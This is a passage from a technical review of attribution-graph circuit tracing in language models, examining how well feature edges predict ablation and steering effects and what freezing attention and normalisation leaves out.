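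### Influence has a size but no sign

An edge describes only one step, but a feature often acts on the output through a chain of other features. To combine all the chains, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each target's inputs add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

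N holds the one-step paths, N² the two-step paths, and so on. A node's influence on the output is the probability-weighted average of its influence on each output token.

Suppose feature C receives +1 from feature A, −2 from feature B, +2 from feature D and +1 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 2, and the absolute values of its inputs add up to 6. Suppose also that A supplies half of B's input and the rest comes from a token embedding. If the features stay active, ablating A removes its +1 from C but also halves B's −2, so the two changes cancel and C's pre-activation stays at 2.

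| Feature | Influence on C | Change in C's pre-activation if ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 |
| D | 1/3 = 0.33 | −2 |

A and D have the same influence, but ablating A does nothing. The signed edges are enough to predict this, but taking absolute values discards the signs. Like GradDrop, influence is useful for deciding which features to examine, but it can't show whether a feature raises or lowers its target. It also doesn't give the size of the change, because it is a share of the target's inputs.

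### How to patch a feature that writes to many layers

Ablating a cross-layer feature is harder than ablating a neuron, because subtracting the feature's contribution at every layer during a forward pass can count the same effect twice. For example, the real MLP at layer 3 may respond to layer 2's output. Removing the feature's contribution at layer 2 then changes layer 3's output, and subtracting the feature's layer 3 contribution changes it again.

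Constrained patching avoids this by computing all the changes in advance:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers and a steering factor M, where 0 ablates the feature and −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer in the range, add (M − 1) · a_s · d_s,ℓ to the recorded MLP output.
4. Run the model again with these vectors in place of the MLP outputs in the range, and let the MLPs after the range compute normally.

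Nothing inside the range can respond to the patch except through the changes made in step 3. Iterative patching relaxes this restriction by recomputing the features inside the range as the patch changes their inputs, and inserting their new contributions too. This captures the knock-on effects inside the range, but only as the transcoder computes them. Errors also build up, because the method re-encodes and decodes the activations at each layer.

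Suppose a feature in layer 1 excites a feature in layer 3, which excites one in layer 6, and the first has no direct edge to the last. Suppressing the first gives different results depending on the patch:

| Patch | Layer 3 feature | Layer 6 feature | What computes the change in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, layers 1–2 | Falls | Falls, if the graph is right | The real MLP layers |
| Constrained, layers 1–5 | Falls | Unchanged | – |
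| Iterative, layers 1–5 | Falls | Falls | The transcoder |

The layer 3 result is the same in every row, but it proves little because attention is held fixed. The patch adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector affects the target through the same fixed weights that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm these direct effects, and that confirmation is guaranteed when the patch ends at the target's own layer. They regard the knock-on effects as the real test, and only the first row tests one against the real model.

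In all these perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues also held the underlying model's attention patterns at their values on the unmodified prompt. Patches therefore couldn't change where heads attend in either model. The results show how well the graph predicts the rest of the network when attention patterns are fixed, and they exclude errors the graph would make by ignoring changes in attention.

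### Predicting single ablations

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence on 20 prompts. In one experiment, they ablated each feature in each graph, using constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and recorded the activations of downstream features. They then compared each source's influence on each target with the absolute change in the target's activation, divided by its original activation.

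The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. If the two were jointly normal, then of any two pairs, the one with the larger influence would also have the larger effect about 76% of the time. In the three plotted examples, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect (a false negative).

The result is weaker than it looks because the single figure combines direct and knock-on effects, even though the experiment nearly forces only the direct ones. Cross-layer transcoders may make this worse because they are designed to shorten the paths between features, and shorter paths put more of the influence on direct edges. On one prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for a transcoder whose features each write to one layer. Ameisen and colleagues also say the choice of layer range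 was arbitrary.

In the other experiment, they ablated each feature and measured how much the model's output distribution changed, using KL divergence. They compared the feature's influence on the output, its direct edge to the output, and its activation as predictors of this effect. Influence predicted it best and activation worst. Direct edges ignore every path through another feature, so this is some evidence that those paths are informative.

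They calculated these correlations on logarithms, which suits a metric that grows with the square of a small change. A high correlation on this scale doesn't show that the influence scores have the right size, because the correlation would also be 1 if the effect were always proportional to the square or the cube of the influence.

### Comparing the whole response

A graph makes predictions about every feature, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared the complete responses of the local replacement model and the underlying model to the same change at one token position. For each model, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get the net change at each later layer. They tested changes along a random direction, changes along a feature's input vector, and changes to an earlier feature. They consider the last kind the closest to what the model normally encounters.

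One layer later, the net changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the normalised error is the squared length of the difference divided by the squared length of the real change, predicting no change scores 1. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the lowest possible error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and a prediction of the right length scores 0.4. So the error comes mostly from the direction of the predicted change and hardly at all from its size.

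Errors in direction grew gradually with depth, while errors in size compounded much faster, especially for the larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the local replacement model lacks working normalisation, which in the underlying model rescales the residual stream as it grows. If so, attention was frozen in both models, but normalisation only in the local replacement model. Transcoders whose features write to only one layer had a lower error one layer later, but their errors then accumulated slightly faster.

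These figures may overstate the graphs' accuracy, because the local replacement model allows features to switch on and off, while the edges describe only the features active on the original prompt. Li's correction addresses this by selecting the active features again.

Ameisen and colleagues report that the predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it. This is a concern for a method that traces chains from the input tokens to the output, although the results of their case studies mostly matched the graphs.

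### Steering groups of features

In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues test specific claims based on a graph. They combine features with similar roles into a supernode, reverse all of its activations, and check whether other supernodes and the output change as expected.

One prompt introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and its acronym, which the model completes as "DAG". In the graph, features for each word activate features for saying its first letter, which lead to the answer. Suppressing a word's features did suppress the matching first-letter features. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA".

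On "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the 9 made it answer 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9+9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6+6 ends in 2. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to.

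The design of these experiments makes them easier to pass in two ways.

The first is the strength of the patch. In the local replacement model, multiplying a feature's activation by M has a direct effect of (M − 1) times the edge. Compared with ablation (M = 0), a factor of −1 doubles the predicted effect and a factor of −5 multiplies it by six. But a JumpReLU feature can't have a negative activation, so the feature itself never produces these states. Doubling the patch also quadruples the quadratic error.

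Ameisen and colleagues chose the factors by experiment because ablation alone often failed to change the output. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for saying "A" had only a minor effect at a factor of −1 but a clear one at −5. They suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest intact. If so, the graph may correctly show the direction of an effect but not how much the output depends on the features it includes.

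The second is the choice of layers. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the one that suppressed the output most. Varying the range is reasonable, because the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and later, and a range that covers those layers prevents the later features from responding. But picking the largest effect always biases the result in the graph's favour. If a supernode had no real effect and ten ranges gave independent random changes with standard deviation σ, the largest suppression would average about 1.5σ. Real ranges overlap, so the bias should be smaller.

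Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". It supports claims such as "these features promote that answer", which state the direction of an effect but not its size. A graph with millions of numerical edges makes far more precise predictions.

### Repeating the experiments on open models

The first replications tested whether the method finds sensible mechanisms in other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, report that graphs for small open models reproduce many of the original findings, but that in many cases there are too many error terms to trace the important steps. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found interpretable structure in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, but also signs that the transcoder may divide the computation differently than earlier circuit analysis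 did.

Much of this work uses an open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. The library offers constrained and iterative patching, and uses iterative patching by default. In one test, they gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the features for California to 10 times their original value, and restricted the patch to layers 16 to 21.

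| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |

This is good evidence that these features represent the state and that the answer depends on them. It is only weak evidence about how accurate the edges are, because Hanna and colleagues chose large factors and did not compare the size of the change with a prediction.

The size of a steering effect can depend more on the transcoder than on the model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated an Anthropic experiment on rhyme planning with several open models and cross-layer transcoders, and measured how much steering raised the probability of the intended word. The best result ranged from a 3.8-fold increase to more than a million-fold, depending on the transcoder.

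Ratios like these can mislead when the starting probability is tiny. One combination multiplied the word's probability by 33,860 but raised it only to 0.009. Another multiplied it by 157 and reached 0.0000045. The strongest transcoders reached 0.48 to 0.85, which would change what the model writes. Two researchers running the experiment with different transcoders could therefore get different results, and one could accurately report a success while the other accurately reported a marginal effect.

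Features that look alike can also have different effects when steered. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for green. When researchers inhibited one of them and asked the model for the colour of grass, it answered "Red" instead of "Green", but inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature's strongest downstream connections were to features for hexadecimal colour codes.

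The researchers then collected ten groups of similar features in which only one steered the output, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the features' usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw their downstream connections. The connections therefore carry some information about causal effects, but not much. These connections were averaged over many prompts, unlike the edges in a graph for one prompt.

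Some evaluations don't test a graph's predictions. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* scored simplified graphs of Gemma-2-2B on five prompts for replacement and completeness, which averaged 0.54 and 0.83. Both scores measure how much of the graph's influence passes through features instead of error terms. They are computed entirely from the graph's own edges, so a graph could score 1 on both and still mispredict every intervention. The post lists ablation and steering tests as future work.

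Interventions can also be circular if researchers run them in the local replacement model. Mazur and colleagues point out that the effects of perturbing this model match the graph by definition, because the graph came from it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) freezes attention during its tests and describes them as interventions on the replacement model, so its results may depend partly on the transcoder's approximation of the computation.

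Few studies have compared edge weights with measured effects. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) did so for edges between sparse autoencoder features, using 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, it compared the edge's weight with the measured change in the target feature's pre-activation. The correlations were substantial but fell as the conversations got longer, which the paper attributes to higher-order effects that a first-order estimate omits. Because the comparison covered only the strongest edges, it could reveal false positives but not important connections whose weights were too low.

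Mazur and colleagues ablated features in the original FLUX.1 and found average Spearman correlations of 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. These results are the closest counterpart to the 0.72 of Ameisen and colleagues, but they come from a harder test, because Mazur and colleagues let the model's attention change in response to the ablations.

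## What changes when attention and normalisation are free to respond?

An attribution graph describes a network whose attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed at their values on one prompt. In the real network, both can change when a feature changes. The graph can therefore mispredict the effect of an intervention even if the transcoder makes no errors and every edge is exact.

### Two ways to change a head's output

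Take one token that an attention head attends to, with weight w, and write u for what its value would add to a later quantity, such as a feature's pre-activation, at a weight of 1. The token then contributes wu. If a patch changes the weight by Δw and the value's contribution by Δu, the total changes by

w·Δu + u·Δw + Δw·Δu

For a very small patch, the product of the two changes, ΔwΔv, is negligible. The change in the weighted value is then the weight times the change in value, plus the value times the change in weight, as in the product rule from calculus. An attribution with frozen attention keeps only the first of these two terms. An ordinary gradient keeps both, but it estimates Δw from the slope of the softmax in the base run, and it drops ΔwΔv.

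Suppose w is 0.6, u is 3, and the other tokens contribute nothing. Ablating a feature at the token might lower u by 2, lower the token's attention score by 2, or both. In the last row of the table, the head starts out saturated, with a weight of 0.9975, and the ablation lowers the score by 8.

| What the ablation changes | Measured change | Frozen attention | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
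| Value only | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Score only | −1.29 | 0 | −1.44 |
| Both | −1.63 | −1.20 | −2.64 |
| Score only, saturated head | −2.63 | 0 | −0.06 |

Freezing adds no error in the first row, however large the patch, but misses the whole effect in the second. In the third row, the frozen estimate is closer than the gradient because the gradient subtracts the full loss from the value and the full loss from the weight, counting the same lost output twice. Both estimates fail in the last row.

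A frozen attribution predicts the real network's response only for features that don't change the attention weights. An ordinary gradient estimates the full response, with errors due to curvature.

An experiment that also freezes attention can't detect the problem. In the second row, the graph would predict no change and the frozen experiment would measure none, so the two would match even though the feature's real effect is −1.29. All the perturbation experiments by Ameisen and colleagues have this limitation, including the one that gave the correlation of 0.72.

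Later work has mostly kept the same design. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes its direct effects as exact but notes that they leave out the features' impact on attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the features' activation functions, so features can't switch on or off. In describing their circuit-tracer library, Hanna and colleagues say that transcoder circuits often miss the features relevant to attention.

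### Two prompts where the graph missed the mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation. They also found many prompts where it was, and they call their graphs for these prompts "essentially useless". They give two examples, which Kamath and colleagues later revisited in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Models do this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The graph contains strong edges from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output. These edges are correct, but they show only that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graph doesn't show that it attended there because "Aunt" came just before. Ameisen and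 colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain induction, so on this prompt theirs might count as a regression.

The second prompt is a multiple-choice question asking when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but omits the step in which the model picks out 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They could only conjecture how the features steer attention.

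The same gap may affect graphs that look complete. In the acronym example, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on attention patterns, where the graph can't show its effect.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

To fill the gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores in terms of features. The query in a head's score for two tokens is a linear function of the residual stream at one token, and the key is a linear function of the stream at the other. If sparse autoencoders split both streams into features, the score splits into pairs:

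score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here i indexes the query-side features and j the key-side features, a and b are their activations, v is a feature's direction, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each side also has a bias term and an error term, and with these included the pairs add up to the score. If 100 features are active on each side, one head has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms for one pair of tokens. Researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

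Query-key pairs are the natural unit because neither the query nor the key produces attention alone. Nanda describes the heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification as a logical AND. The query encodes which name the sentence repeats, the key encodes which name is at each position, and the head's attention depends on both.

A head can also combine several such tests. When a prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, while features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms between these pairs are weak, so the two tests are largely separate.

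The pairs' effects add up for the score but not for the attention weight. Suppose the two pairs contribute 3 and 2 to a score that is 5 above the combined score of the other tokens, so the weight is 0.993. Removing the first pair lowers the weight to 0.88, and removing the second lowers it to 0.95. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, a fall more than three times the sum of the separate falls. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between tokens. It scores every token, including negative contributions, but someone has to inspect the scores by hand to find out why a head didn't attend elsewhere.

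Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so no path contains more than one head and they can compute each head's share of an edge. The other designs they considered accumulated more reconstruction error across layers.

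This choice loses one advantage of transcoders because the MLP layers are nonlinear again, so an edge that passes through an MLP layer is a local slope instead of an exact contribution.

The attention weights are also still fixed. A head's share of an edge includes its attention weight on the original prompt, and the graph doesn't recompute that weight after a change. The method therefore explains the observed weights but doesn't predict how they would respond. It also linearises any normalisation before the queries and keys. The Sally analysis ignores positional information, which might matter if the prompt mentioned two aunts.

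### Steering only the attention

The interventions in this work test the mechanism that the earlier graphs left out. For the Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried most of the edge between the two tokens, which were between 3% and 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. A graph with frozen attention would predict no change, because this intervention affects the output only through the attention weights.

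On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, and in two variants they also injected them into option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. They could not fully trace how the model works out which option is correct, because error terms hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

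In one example, a model is asked whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but answers "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. In the attribution graphs for both prompts, the features leading to the answer receive strong inputs from features on "banana", and the differences between those inputs don't explain the different answers. The information is carried by different sets of heads. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others attend to it when the colour doesn't. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the heads' queries moved attention from the first set to the second and flipped the answer to "No". The earlier type of graph sums over heads, so it would hide this difference.

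These experiments show the direction of the effects on a few prompts in one model. Kamath and colleagues track the model's top prediction as they vary the steering strength, which doesn't test whether the size of a pair's contribution predicts the size of the change.

### Tracing the attention weight itself

A method called ACC++ deals with the softmax directly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, ask which earlier components cause a head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs one forward pass, with no transcoder and no contrasting prompt:

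1. Pick a head, the token it attends from and the token it attends to.
2. Split the residual stream at the first token into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers, plus the embedding.
3. Split the head's matrix W into its singular directions, a set of matched query-side and key-side directions. Each component's output along each query-side direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove them from the top, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

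ACC++ does the same for the key side. It starts from the components that write directly to the logit of interest and repeats the process for the heads it finds, working back towards the input.

Because step 4 recomputes the softmax over all tokens, a signal that raises every token's score equally counts for nothing. The earlier version, ACC, used a linear stand-in for the softmax and found much larger circuits:

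| Model, indirect object identification | ACC components | ACC++ components | ACC edges | ACC++ edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Removing the smaller set of signals still pushes each attention weight below the threshold, so many of the components in ACC's circuits were unnecessary for explaining where the heads attended. The linear approximation isn't the only reason ACC included them, since ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly.

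The removals in step 4 happen inside a single head's calculation, so the rest of the model does not respond to them. To test the whole model, Franco and colleagues ablated subsets of the signals on indirect object identification. The ablations often measurably affected the model's performance, although they barely changed the residual stream (its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.99).

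An automatic description of a signal passed if a language model judge matched it to contexts where the signal was strong significantly more often than to random contexts. Descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also has the opposite gap to attribution graphs. Every edge in its circuits ends at an attention head, so a circuit can show an MLP layer as a cause but not what drove that layer.

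### Freezing the normalisation factor

Nanda worked out how a gradient treats layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its length. A small change at right angles to the vector passes through as if the denominator were constant, while a change along the vector has no effect because normalisation cancels changes in length.

The gradient through layer normalisation ignores any change along the current residual stream vector. This hardly matters for small components, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions one head's output is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream. But patching the whole stream replaces the vector with another of similar length, and if the two point in different directions, a large part of the change lies along the old vector. Nanda had expected near-perfect estimates for the residual stream just before the output,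 where almost all the remaining computation is linear, but found that layer normalisation made them inaccurate.

To fix this, Nanda suggested treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. This is sound if the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything, but Nanda considered it an open question whether models do. Kramár and colleagues analysed the fix for a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. The table applies their formulas to a vector that starts at (1, 0). The error is the distance between the estimated and true results.

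| Vector after the patch | True result | Error of the gradient | Error with a frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 2.24 | 2.00 |

Freezing the normalisation scale is exact when the original and patched vectors have the same length. Apart from some unusual cases, it is also more accurate than the gradient whenever the angle between the vectors is more than 60 degrees. When the vectors are close together, it is often less accurate than the gradient. Kramár and colleagues therefore expected freezing to help with patches to the residual stream but not to heads or neurons, though they did not test this experimentally.

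GIM provides the best experimental support. It also treats the scale factor as constant, and it did worse when it didn't in the test that removed input tokens. Removing many tokens together is a large patch, so this result fits the toy analysis.

Attribution graphs freeze the normalisation denominators for every feature, large or small. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this causes the graphs' errors in effect size. They also note that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, including their 18-layer one.

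A simplified network shows how this growth could lead to errors in size. Suppose the stream starts with length 1, and each later layer adds a vector in the same direction, proportional to its normalised input, until the length is 10. A patch then lengthens the early stream by 0.2. If normalisation responds to the patch, every later layer receives the same input as before, so the final length is 10.2. If the denominators are frozen, every later layer receives an input 20% larger and writes 20% more, so the final length is 12. The frozen model predicts a change in the right direction but ten times too large. This explanation could be tested by letting the denominators respond in the local replacement model and checking whether the errors in size shrink.

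### The same intervention, frozen and free

Researchers have rarely measured how much difference freezing makes. The only direct comparison in print for feature interventions seems to be Kamath and colleagues' note on the Sally experiment. They had to steer 3% to 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

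The note's explanation is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it instead. Freezing attention prevents this, so the same intervention does more damage in the frozen network than in the real one. The note covers one prompt, gives no effect sizes and leaves a fuller study to later work.

Backup heads compensate in a similar way, and Nanda thinks they do it by adjusting their attention patterns. In the study where compensation restored about 0.7 of what an ablation removed, an experiment with frozen attention patterns would overestimate the ablation's effect more than threefold if all the compensation came from changes in those patterns.

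Freezing can therefore hide the effect of features that act through queries and keys, as the steering on "Sally" shows, and exaggerate the effect of features whose removal later heads would compensate for. No one can tell which error is larger for a given edge without measurements.

Other results give only indirect evidence. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, who froze attention, Mazur and colleagues let it respond and found lower correlations. But their study used an image generator with different transcoders and scores, so freezing may explain none of the gap. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activation plateaus barely depend on attention outputs, which suggests that attention's response matters little for some changes to the whole residual stream.

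The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because the circuit-tracer library already computes attribution graphs and patches features in open models. It would ablate the same feature over the same layers twice, once with attention and normalisation frozen and once with both free, and compare the two measured effects with the graph's prediction. The gap between the prediction and the frozen effect would show how well the transcoder approximates the MLP layers, and the gap between the frozen and free effects would show what freezing leaves out.
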